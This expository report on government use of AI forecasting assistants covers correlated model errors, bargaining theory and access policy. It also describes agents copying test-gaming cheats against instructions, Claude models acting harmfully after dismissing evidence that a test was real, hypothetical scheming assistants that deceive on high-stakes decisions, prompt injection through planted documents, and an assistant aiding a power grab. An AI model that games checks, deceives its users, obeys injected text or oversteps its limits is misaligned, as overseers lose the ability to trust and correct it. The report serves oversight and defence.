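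An assistant that asks questions and withholds answers can force people to think first. Ming tested this with a separate group of 30 people. In that group, 30% reasoned well with the model, compared with 21% in the main group, but people who would otherwise have copied its answers did no better than people without AI. Participants rated the experience one or two out of ten, so an organisation would struggle to get staff to use such a tool.

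A separate team that never sees the assistant's forecast makes errors independent of the assistant's and stays in practice. This costs a second set of salaries, so it makes sense mainly for the few questions where a wrong answer could be catastrophic. Schoenegger and colleagues did not consistently find that sharing an assistant made a crowd's forecasts too alike. This weakens the case for separate teams on routine questions, though the study used only six questions.

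The most direct way to address the problem of unusual cases is to show an assistant's record by type of question. A minister could see, for example, that the assistant does well on floods but has forecast only four dam failures. The cadets' response to the "thoroughly tested" label suggests that trained people can use such information, but the public's response suggests that others may overlook it. A label also gives much less detail than a record, and the experiments described here did not isolate the effect of showing a detailed record.

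The argument for slowing the decision is based mostly on common sense. People relied on advice more in the harder rounds of the aircraft task, but those rounds don't show what effect an extra hour would have had. More time helps only if someone uses it to check a fact, and in a crisis like the one aboard the Vincennes, people may have only minutes.

### Whether to adjust the forecast

If the assistant is more accurate than the minister's staff, perhaps they should use its estimate unchanged. The losses in both meta-analyses support this, as does the Kickstarter tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute has also found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment disputes that comparison, but most officials forecast less accurately than superforecasters.

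The mathematics of combining two estimates shows when a less accurate person can still help. Let a be the assistant's typical error, h the person's larger one, and ρ the correlation between their errors. If neither is biased in one direction, giving the person's estimate some weight improves the result only when

ρ < a / h

Suppose the person's errors are typically twice as large as the assistant's. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best weighted average of their estimates gives the person 20% of the weight. Its typical error is 11% smaller than the assistant's alone, while that of an equally weighted average is 12% larger. If the correlation is 0.5 or more, which is plausible when both have read the same news, the best weight for the person is zero.

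Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI. The formula supports this for people who are about as accurate as the AI and make different mistakes, but it gives much less support to adjustments that a busy official makes on a hunch.

One reply is that averages hide rare failures. Suppose that human adjustments cost $10,000 for each ordinary forecast, and that one forecast in a thousand contains an error that would cost $20 million. The adjustments then save money only if people catch that error more than half the time. Someone who knows that an enemy has changed tactics, or that a sensor has broken, might well catch it. But people in the older advice experiment did worse than unaided people whenever the AI was wrong, so an organisation shouldn't assume that a human reviewer will notice the error. It can plant errors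 and measure how often people catch them.

The other reply is that someone must answer for the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets two conditions for this. The system has to respond to human reasons, and its behaviour has to be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. If a minister approves whatever the assistant produces, the system meets neither condition. But the minister can be accountable for a decision without changing the forecast behind it. For example, the minister can accept a forecast of a 2% risk and still lower the reservoir because the town below has no evacuation plan.

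Keeping the forecast separate from the decision also addresses the objection that accuracy is not the only goal. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study in which AI support improved demand forecasts and reduced waste but also lowered sales. A manager who cares about sales should order more stock than the forecast demand. Raising the forecast instead would hide the reason for the larger order and make the record of forecast accuracy unreliable.

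On present evidence, staff should by default leave the assistant's estimate unchanged on questions where it has a better record than they do. They should be free to override it, without harm to their careers, when they can name a fact it lacked or a change that makes the case unlike any that has been tested. The organisation should save both the original and the revised estimates and score their accuracy. If the revised estimates are no more accurate after about a hundred questions, staff should keep reporting missing facts but stop changing the estimates.

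## Hidden errors, misleading assistants and attacks

Testing an assistant on a hundred scored questions can show that it is usually more accurate than the staff who use it, but reveals little about rare failures. If the assistant makes a disastrous mistake on one question in a thousand, the test has a 90% chance of missing it. A ministry could catch such a mistake by asking several assistants and acting only when they agree, but only if the assistants make different mistakes.

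### Advisers that fail together

Most assistants run on models from a handful of companies, and those models learn from much of the same text. Suppose k forecasters each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ. The expected squared error of their average is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

If the errors are uncorrelated, this is σ²/k, so ten forecasters cut the squared error to a tenth. In general, the group does only as well as a smaller number of independent forecasters:

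k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | What ten forecasters are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 |

Adding more forecasters hardly helps, because even an unlimited number is worth only 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.6.

The 0.39 figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted the answer most of 100 people gave as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but differences in difficulty explained little of the shortfall.

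Suppose ten assistants, each right 70% of the time, all tell a minister that an attack is under way, and the chance beforehand was 50%. If the assistants are independent, the chance rises to 99.98%. If their agreement is worth only 2.2 independent votes, it rises to about 87%.

Forecasts may overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models that answered 568 Metaculus questions without doing any research. That figure overstates how much their mistakes overlap, because luck affects every forecaster's error in the same way. Two people who correctly give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have identical errors on every toss. All three models also gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of shared error. Averaging their forecasts would not remove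 that bias.

Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another, at least about twice the rate expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models were more alike. Even the formula above may be too optimistic, because it uses only correlations between pairs of models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that, on open-ended questions in mathematics, programming and science, these correlations understated how often every model failed at once by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

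Correlated errors also occur outside language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined models that forecast COVID-19 cases for a public American collection and found a cluster of 14 whose errors had an average correlation of 0.86.

### Finding and reducing shared error

Buying assistants from different companies helps less than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim from their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors:

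p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two assistants accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept about 2.5%. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Choosing a second model from a different family can bring no benefit if that model is less accurate.

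It is better to choose models by how their past errors differ. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own, but excluding it made the score about 1.7 points worse, while excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made it less than 0.1 points worse. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because the questions came from a single tournament.

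A ministry can check its own records for errors that its assistants share. Suppose two assistants were each badly wrong on 20 of the same 200 questions. If their errors were independent, both would be badly wrong on about two questions. If both were badly wrong on twelve, the ministry should give their agreement much less weight. The ministry can also give the assistants different starting evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that this can prevent herding.

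Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. An evaluator asks each assistant, in separate conversations, whether the leak in a dam is larger than last year and whether it is the same size or smaller. If both assistants say yes to both questions, they share an error, whether or not the leak has grown. But the check misses cases where both assistants reject the true statement and accept the false one. In the researchers' example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs of opposite statements. They also both accept the true statement in 6 of those 10, so the check misses the other 4 shared errors. Training an assistant to be consistent makes the check less useful, because a larger share of its remaining errors will be hidden.

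High confidence doesn't rule out a shared error either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models were often highly confident when they gave the same wrong answer, although the sample had only 46 science questions.

### Bad habits that spread between agents

Agents that work together can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that agents could pass only by writing code to trick it. The instructions forbade such tricks. With the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, the rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% among those that saw only honest work.

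Cheating still spread after an AI reviewer caught it. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record also cheated. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads because agents treat a mark of acceptance as permission and because the record shows them a method that passes the test. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission but leaves the method in the record.

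An epistemic assistant often divides its research among agents that share notes. One agent might cite a page it failed to open, and if an automatic check accepted the citation, others might do the same. This is an extrapolation, because Vaid tested only programming and planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differ, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

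The results still suggest some precautions:

- **Remove rejected work from the shared record.** Marking it as rejected leaves other agents free to copy it.
- **Start new tasks with new agents.** On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% did. The rate was 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.
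- **Warn early, and more than once.** With one cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and two cut it to 2. But once the record had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning.
- **Don't tell agents that passing the check is enough.** Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading one sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests was accepted.

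A supervisor should be suspicious when one agent uses an unusual shortcut and several others soon do the same. Staff can check by opening a sample of the cited pages themselves.

### Mistaking a real situation for an exercise

An assistant can read every report correctly and still be wrong about its own situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in September that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the problem as both "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow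 task.

The error in handling evidence matters for an assistant that a government uses in both drills and real crises. Suppose an assistant is 99.9% sure it is in a drill, and then sees something that is 100 times more likely in a real crisis. Its estimate of the chance that the crisis is real should rise to about 9%. A second, independent sign of the same strength should raise it to about 91%. An assistant that explains away each sign separately, and starts again from 99.9%, will never reach 91%. Even at 9%, it should stop and ask someone, because asking does little harm.

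Discounting a warning sign is sometimes right, as when Petrov discounted the missile alarm in 1983, but he had other evidence. An assistant should treat "this is a drill" as a premise, list the evidence against it and state what would overturn it. Ordinary software can check some of that evidence, such as whether the system is connected to live data. Testers can also plant clues that a drill is real and see whether the assistant reports them.

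One warning sign in the logs is reasoning that mentions contrary evidence and then dismisses it without checking. Finding such passages takes a thorough search. Anthropic's first review of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

### Slanted assistants

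An assistant may also favour its developer's interests, for example when a minister asks it whether to regulate AI companies. This bias could come from deliberate instructions or from training that unintentionally rewarded certain answers. It would barely affect an average accuracy score over hundreds of unrelated questions.

In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests comparing answers to questions that differ only in what they imply for a sensitive subject. For example, a ministry could ask about a safety failure at the assistant's developer, then ask the same question with a rival's name. A more evasive answer, a different tone or a different choice of sources would be a warning sign. Testers can also check whether the assistant contradicts itself to different audiences. In a broader test, people discuss topics related to a subject with the assistant, then answer questions about that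 subject. If they systematically do worse than they would have without the assistant, it may be misleading them, even if each of its statements is true.

Finnveden also suggests that groups with different political views could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers agree. Agreement between systems whose developers want opposite answers would be good evidence against political slant. It would be weaker evidence that the answers are true, since the systems could share errors from their training data.

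### Testing people with a misleading assistant

A more serious possibility is that an assistant has aims of its own and answers honestly until a false answer would be especially useful to it. Scoring its ordinary forecasts cannot rule this out, because its record would be excellent, so Finnveden proposes testing whether the people it advises would notice a false answer.

A red team makes an assistant as subtly misleading as it can. Other people then use the assistant to forecast events one to twelve months ahead, and the researchers see whether they notice the deception or end up with terrible forecasts. This period is long enough for false reasoning to remain plausible but short enough for the researchers to see the outcomes. A ministry running such a test should give some participants an honest assistant and not tell anyone which kind they have. Otherwise, people who distrust everything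 would appear good at detecting deception.

If the misleading assistant succeeds, Finnveden thinks people should assume that a scheming AI could mislead them about medium- and long-range forecasts. He would probably say the same of short-range forecasts in rare, high-stakes situations that the AI could recognise. With ordinary short-range forecasts, the outcomes would soon expose the deception.

A good result would be less conclusive. If none of 30 participants is fooled, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. Participants who know they are in an experiment may also be more alert than tired officials, and a future model may deceive better than today's red team.

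Two of the experiments on how people use advice come close to this test, but neither used an assistant designed to deceive. The overconfident assistant in Schoenegger and colleagues' study made obvious errors, and the wrong advice in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task appeared at random. A deceptive assistant would choose when to mislead people and which arguments to use, so these results may underestimate the risk.

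### Supervising a more capable system

Scalable oversight research studies how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than the people checking them. In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a judge decides between them. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable model supervises a more capable one, to test how much of the stronger model's ability is retained. Gorbett and colleagues point out that these methods depend on the check still being informative when the model being checked is wrong. A debate won't expose a false assumption that both models share.

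Finnveden describes another approach, in which the assistant breaks its argument into small steps and people check some of them. Suppose an argument has 40 steps, one of which is false, and a checker who always recognises a false step examines ten at random. The checker has a 25% chance of finding it. Over ten such arguments, the chance of catching at least one false step is 94%. Spot checks are therefore good at catching an assistant that deceives routinely, but much worse at catching one that deceives only on the decision that matters most. For that decision, people should check every step that the conclusion depends on.

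Other researchers try to find out what a model has learned, regardless of what it tells its users. Finnveden suggests that an AI trained to predict share prices might develop valuable ideas about the world while its developers see only the predicted prices. One method uses a probe, a simple program trained to read a model's internal activity. Gorbett and colleagues found that two probes both accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' written answers. The probes were more accurate, but their errors overlapped just as much.

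The same study trained a detector to find shared errors among claims that two models both accepted. On familiar kinds of data, it ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. On unfamiliar data, which a crisis is likely to produce, the figure fell to about 65%. The models' errors were also unintentional, and deliberate deception might be harder to detect.

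Oversight research currently offers useful extra checks but no way to certify that an assistant is honest. An organisation should not take an irreversible step on an assistant's advice alone.

### Planted documents and hidden instructions

An honest assistant can still mislead its users if an adversary tampers with what it reads, for example by publishing a false document for it to find. The foreign ministry described earlier gave renewed war in the Strait of Hormuz a 30% chance, rising to 72% if insurers stopped covering ships. One convincing false report that insurers had stopped could be enough to raise the estimate to 72%.

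The assistant should allow for this. If it assumes a 10% chance that such a report would appear even though insurance cover continued, the report raises its estimate of the risk of war to 59% instead of 72%. The ministry can then phone an insurer to check the report. Rerunning a forecast with each important source left out in turn is a good general check. If removing one document changes the answer a lot, a person should find out who produced it and when. A source that nobody had heard of before the crisis deserves particular suspicion, and so does one that answers the ministry's exact question.

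Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, call for technical systems that track provenance, meaning where information came from. They also want AI agents' claims to be open to being proved wrong. They cite an estimate that about 9% of American news articles are partly or fully AI-generated, which suggests how easy it has become to produce plausible text. Provenance can show that a document came from a ministry's website, but not that its contents are true.

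A document may also contain instructions aimed at the assistant. A language model receives both its user's request and its sources as text, so it may treat a sentence in a web page as a command. It could then omit a source, slant a summary or leak private information. Telling the model to ignore such commands is not enough, because it may fail to recognise them. It is safer to limit what the assistant can do if it is fooled. The part that reads outside documents should not be able to access confidential files or send messages, and ordinary software should enforce those limits. Warning signs include the assistant opening a file nobody asked about or dropping a subject after reading a particular page.

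### Breaking into the system

Intruders may also target the assistant's own database. On 24 November 2026, the American government technology site Nextgov reported that hackers had breached a system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*). One person familiar with the matter confirmed the breach. A second said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems.

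The New York Times first reported the breach. Its article, republished by The Straits Times as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), says that the system searched public, unclassified material for intelligence insights, much as an epistemic assistant might, and that the breach also affected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Starks (2026) confirmed the incident for the news site CyberScoop in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*. All three reports rely on anonymous sources, who may overlap, so the reports should not count as three independent confirmations. The ODNI said, through an official, that critical capabilities had not been disrupted.

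Investigators did not know who was responsible. According to the New York Times, some early signs suggested China, including the use of an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released. But the tool had been public since July and researchers had linked it to scores of attacks around the world, so its use alone is weak evidence of who was behind this attack.

Even public material can be sensitive once analysts have worked with it. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that seeing what analysts search for gives "a solid look at U.S. intelligence priorities and blind spots". An assistant's logs could reveal more, because officials type in their questions, their assumptions and the options they are considering. Bernstein also said that such systems are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the internet.

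The New York Times report describes exposed information but does not mention any altered records. Altered records would be more dangerous to an assistant's users than a leak, because they could change what the users think rather than only reveal it. An organisation can keep the assistant's questions and conclusions on a separate system from the one that collects web pages, and delete logs it no longer needs. It can also keep dated copies of the database where an intruder can't reach them, and regularly compare them with the current database. If a past entry has changed and no staff member changed it, the organisation should recheck every conclusion that depends on that entry.

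## Sharing assessments, unequal access and misuse

Hackers who copy an assistant's conclusions let one government secretly see what another believes. Sometimes both governments would be safer if they saw the same assessment openly, because wars can start when each side expects to win.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states go to war at all. War is costly, so whatever the result, both sides would have done better to agree on it without fighting. Suppose two states are dividing $100. War would cost each state $20 and give each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

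If each state is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. In general, let p_A and p_B be each side's estimate of its own chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be their costs of war as a share of the prize. A deal that both prefer exists only when

p_A + p_B < 1 + c_A + c_B

The right-hand side here is 1.4. If each side puts its own chance at 80%, the left-hand side is 1.6 and there is no deal. If both then see a trusted forecast that gives each side a 50% chance, they might each move only halfway towards it, to 65%. The sum would fall to 1.3, and any split that gives each side more than $45 would work. A shared forecast can therefore help even if neither side fully believes it.

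### Why rivals don't simply tell each other

States know more than their rivals do about their own forces and willingness to fight, and they have reasons to hide or exaggerate both. If threatening to fight wins concessions, every state will do it whether or not it means it, so the rival learns nothing from the threat. Mobilising troops is more convincing because it is costly, but it also brings war closer.

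Fearon gives the example of July 1914. Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but German leaders expected a bluff. Germany's foreign secretary wrote, "There is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Germany's chancellor hid how firmly he backed Austria and pretended to support British mediation. Britain's foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

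The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows why a shared forecast would need to draw on more than public evidence. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not prove this to the Russians without weakening its planned attack. Most European observers shared Russia's confidence, so an assistant that relied on public evidence would probably have made the Russians even less willing to compromise.

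An assistant might do better if both sides gave it confidential information. *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, an overview of a series from Forethought, describes possible neutral systems that would use such information from each party to find bargains. Japan could then have revealed its strength without revealing its plan, provided it trusted the system not to leak. But each side would still want to send data that made it look good, so the system would be most useful for facts it could check, such as the number of missiles at a base, and least useful for assessing a leader's willingness to fight.

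Fearon's argument also assumes that leaders are rational and bear the losses of war themselves. A leader who expects to gain personally while soldiers and civilians suffer may refuse a good deal no matter how accurate the forecast is.

### Agreeing on the facts and still fighting

Two sides can agree on every probability and still go to war if they don't trust each other's future conduct. Suppose the $100 prize is available in each of two years, and the winner of a war keeps it for both. A declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year. War this year would be worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = $120 to it. War next year would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = $0, so its rival would have no reason to offer it anything then. Peace is therefore worth at most $100 to the declining state, even if it gets the whole prize this year, so it fights.

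Both states would prefer a peaceful deal that gave the declining state $130 over the two years and the rising one $70, since war would be worth only $40 to the rising state. But nobody can make the rising state keep its promise in the second year. In Fearon's account, the declining state mainly fears the peace it will have to accept later. An accurate shared forecast doesn't remove this problem and may create it by revealing a decline that a state had not noticed.

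A first-strike advantage causes a similar problem. If whichever side attacks first has a 75% chance of winning the original $100, each expects $55 from a surprise attack, and no split gives both that much. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. He thinks it more often leaves fewer workable deals, which makes other problems harder to solve.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It concludes that mistrust about how rivals will behave in the future, more than private information, creates a significant risk that one state will attack before another succeeds. A state that learned from a forecast that its rival was two years from a decisive lead would still not know how to make that rival share power afterwards.

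Fearon argues that parties can still bargain if being first also looks like an indivisible prize, because they can trade other things or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently drew lots for construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems, since the side that loses the draw, for example, might fight anyway.

Making promises believable helps here. Forethought suggests AI systems that monitor treaties, including inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak what they see. Fearon notes that a rising state can also give up some sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. Companies can make believable promises more easily than states, because two AI developers that lawfully agree to delay a release can ask a court to enforce the contract.

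### A shared model at sea

In the 1970s, diplomats at the United Nations conference on the law of the sea used a shared computer model in negotiations over mining nodules, lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper and other metals. Mining companies would pay a new International Seabed Authority, which would act on behalf of humanity. Developing countries wanted substantial payments, and industrialised countries wanted their companies to earn a decent return, but nobody knew how profitable the mining would be.

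Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a model of the costs and revenues. Lance Antrim, who helped build it, describes its use in a chapter of Nyhart (1985), *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution*. Negotiators could use the model to see how a proposed system of payments would affect a mine's profits and the Authority's income. In the most profitable of six scenarios, the compromise they tested cut a company's annual return from 26.6% to 23.9% and raised almost $2 billion for the Authority. In a much less profitable one, it cut the return from 9.8% to 8.6% and raised $429 million. The Authority would share the risk by collecting less when a mine was less profitable, which mattered to countries that feared driving miners away.

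Antrim attributes the model's influence partly to luck, since nobody had planned for MIT researchers to study seabed mining or for conference delegates to notice their model. The model also gave delegates their first detailed source of economic information. Its builders published their assumptions, submitted the model to technical review and defended it at a seminar. They could change it to test any proposal and did so for every party, although some of the builders belonged to the American delegation. A former American negotiator said the model had shown that some of the rich countries' fears were overblown and that some of the poorer countries' demands were bad economics.

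*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) examines four negotiations that used models and finds that a model can also help a negotiator abandon an entrenched position without seeming to give in to an opponent. The negotiator can say that the model changed how the problem is understood. A shared forecast could give a foreign minister the same excuse.

Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed matters, complained in 1978 that models built on "fictitious data" had turned delegates into "mere spectators" while experts argued. *Financial Arrangements* (Pal, 1979), by the negotiating group's secretary, reports that the mining companies proposed judging each plan by its rate of return, but nobody could say whether a fair return was 1%, 15% or 30%. Developing countries thought an international body would pose less political risk than an unstable government, while miners thought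 they could not predict how an untested body would behave. Pal reports that the group's chairman, Tommy Koh of Singapore, preferred open political bargaining to calculations that only looked objective.

The payment terms agreed in 1979 stayed unchanged for the remaining three years of talks. The United States later demanded a long list of changes, and Antrim regards it as a great tribute that the payment terms were not among them. He had a stake in the model's reputation, but the terms' survival is a matter of record.

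The model's success was also narrow, because it helped delegates agree on how to share the money but not on who should control the seabed. According to the International Seabed Authority (2022), unresolved ideological disputes about the seabed regime were the main reason that the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom rejected the treaty. In 1994 governments revised that part of the treaty and dropped the detailed payment terms. Sebenius had warned that models may be irrelevant when basic values clash.

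The method is still in use. The International Seabed Authority (2022) compared mining models, including a new one it commissioned from MIT and one for the German economics ministry. Disputes are now about what the model counts. In the International Seabed Authority's *Economic Model of the System of Payments and Stakeholder Feedback* (2020), two participants objected that the analysis left out damage to ecosystems. Thaler (2024), in *Updated financial model for deep-sea mining makes more sense, fewer dollars*, found some of the model's manganese prices puzzling. A wrong price can mislead all the negotiators if they rely on one model, so comparing rival models is a sensible precaution.

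*Negotiation as Discovery and Design* (Samarasan, 1990) concludes that all parties should accept a shared model, understand it at some level and feel that the process belongs to them. It suggests giving negotiators a simple version that they can change themselves, linked to a more detailed one for checking. An AI assistant could work in the same way. If two governments disagreed about whether a ceasefire would last, each could enter its own assumptions and compare the forecasts, and the assistant could identify the assumption that accounts for most of the gap. They might find that they agree about the armies and disagree only about whether a militia will obey orders, which is a much smaller question to negotiate and perhaps one that monitors could answer.

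### Agreement among members of the public

More recent evidence about AI and agreement comes mostly from ordinary citizens. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with an AI system called the Habermas Machine. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system chose the statement with the best combined ranking, collected criticisms of it and revised it.

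Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to move closer to agreement. The machine's advantage was small, but it can serve thousands of groups at once.

Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a similar idea to facts. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other both rate it helpful. In July 2025 X began a trial in which AI programs could submit notes under the same rule. In *Supernotes* (2024), Soham De and colleagues found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had a note displayed. When they used AI to combine the existing notes on 100 posts, participants in an experiment preferred the result to the best existing note 75% of the time. The experiment didn't measure how many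 more notes would meet the rule for display on X. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* proposes extending such notes to misleading content everywhere.

These results carry over only weakly to rival governments or companies. The participants had no secrets to protect and nothing to gain by bluffing, and in Fearon's account secrets and bluffing are what cause trouble. They also only had to approve a statement, whereas a government that endorses one may have to withdraw troops. If a system looks for common ground, a rival could even overstate its demands to shift the compromise in its favor.

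The rule behind Community Notes seems more useful than the drafting. Two governments could publish only the factual findings that analysts from both sides had separately rated as accurate. The list might be short, but each leader would know that the other side's experts accepted it. The public evidence for AI is stronger within one country or company, where people disagree but mostly want it to succeed.

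### How owners could misuse an assistant

Good advice also helps people with bad aims. Forethought warns that tools for strategic awareness could make it easier to devise plans that benefit the planner at everyone else's expense. Suppose a few officials want to stay in power after losing an election. Normally they would need legal, military and political advisers, any of whom could refuse to help or warn others. An AI assistant might not refuse or warn anyone, and it could tell the officials which generals were likely to object and which court would be slowest to act.

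Blocking questions about coups is a poor defence against misuse, because officials trying to prevent a coup need to ask the same questions as people plotting one. It would be better to require approval from two separate offices for the most sensitive uses, and to give a court or legislative committee a sealed copy of the logs. Keeping that copy conflicts with the advice to delete old logs in case hackers steal them. One compromise is to delete the working copies and let the court or committee hold the only archive.

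In its essay on existential security, Forethought worries that better coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power. It adds that tools for making binding commitments could make threats as believable as promises, which could start a race to extort opponents.

Forethought argues that if spending more on computing keeps improving forecasts, the richest actors could buy the best foresight and use it to outmanoeuvre or manipulate everyone else. For example, a company that could correctly call 55% of bets that others regard as even would gain an average of 10 cents for each dollar it staked, and could spend part of that on more computing.

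Current evidence suggests that having more computing power gives only a limited advantage on short-term public questions. In the Metaculus tournaments, combining forecasts from more than a handful of strong bots brought little further benefit. Private data may matter more than computing power, since a bank that sees millions of payments has information that others can't find by searching. But computing power could become more important if assistants use long simulations or large teams of agents.

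A state could also use an assistant to choose a moment to attack. Better information is not always safer when only one side has it. Suppose two states again have equal chances of winning $100, and war would cost one of them, A, $20. A can seize part of the prize, after which B must accept the loss or fight. A doesn't know whether war would cost B $10 or $40. B would accept losing $60 in the first case and $90 in the second, so A has two sensible choices:

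| A's estimate that war would cost B $40 | A's average gain from seizing $60 | A's average gain from seizing $90 | Chance of war if A takes the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | $60 | $57 | 0% |
| 60% | $60 | $66 | 40% |

An assistant that raised A's estimate from 45% to 60% could make a safe situation dangerous even if it were perfectly calibrated. If A had perfect knowledge, there would be no war in this example, but A would take $90 from a weak B. B therefore has good reason to fear an assistant that only A can use.

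Leaders can also cite an assistant to justify a choice they have already made. Samarasan describes this happening with computer models, whose results policymakers sometimes used only where they supported an existing strategy. Technical experts had interests too, and the models hid these interests by seeming more objective than they were. A language model makes selective citation easier because its answers vary from run to run. If one run in ten gives a risk estimate low enough to justify a policy, an official who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one such answer.

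An organisation can prevent selective reporting of an assistant's forecasts by fixing the question and the number of runs in advance, saving every result and letting an overseer see them all. A minister who claims that the assistant supported a decision should have to show when staff asked it, because a forecast made afterwards cannot have informed the decision.

### Who should have access

Giving everyone access to an assistant makes it harder for anyone to exploit an advantage in knowledge. Forethought argues that if many people have similar analyses, manipulating public accounts of events becomes much harder. A journalist could check a government's claims, and a small country could enter talks with advice closer to a large one's. Forethought thinks these tools are most likely to be beneficial if they are broadly distributed, and that developing them will probably do more good than harm.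 It considers this a judgement call worth revisiting, because the tools could help unsavoury actors at least as much as they help society at large. Users would also remain unequal under open access if some could afford a thousand times more computing than others.

The best argument for limiting access to vetted bodies is that some answers would directly help an attacker. A health agency may need to know which gap in its defences would let an epidemic spread fastest, but publishing the answer could help someone cause one. A provider can investigate a vetted user and withdraw access, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. However, someone has to decide who is trustworthy, and a government that wanted to hold on to power would approve its own offices and exclude its critics.

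Giving an assistant to both rivals and overseers deals with secrecy between states and abuse within them. Neither rival would have to wonder what the other's assistant had found, and a legislature could question a minister using the same evidence. The seabed talks show that this can work when the parties need a deal and can inspect the model. It would be much harder to set up in a crisis, when each side would suspect the assistant of favouring its owner. Governments would also withhold the secrets that matter most, as Japan did in 1904.

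Forecasts of shared dangers, such as whether an outbreak will spread, should be open to everyone, because one country's preparations usually help others. Assessments that detail weaknesses should be limited to vetted users, provided someone outside the government can inspect what those users ask. Joint access is worth arranging for a particular dispute, preferably before the dispute becomes urgent.

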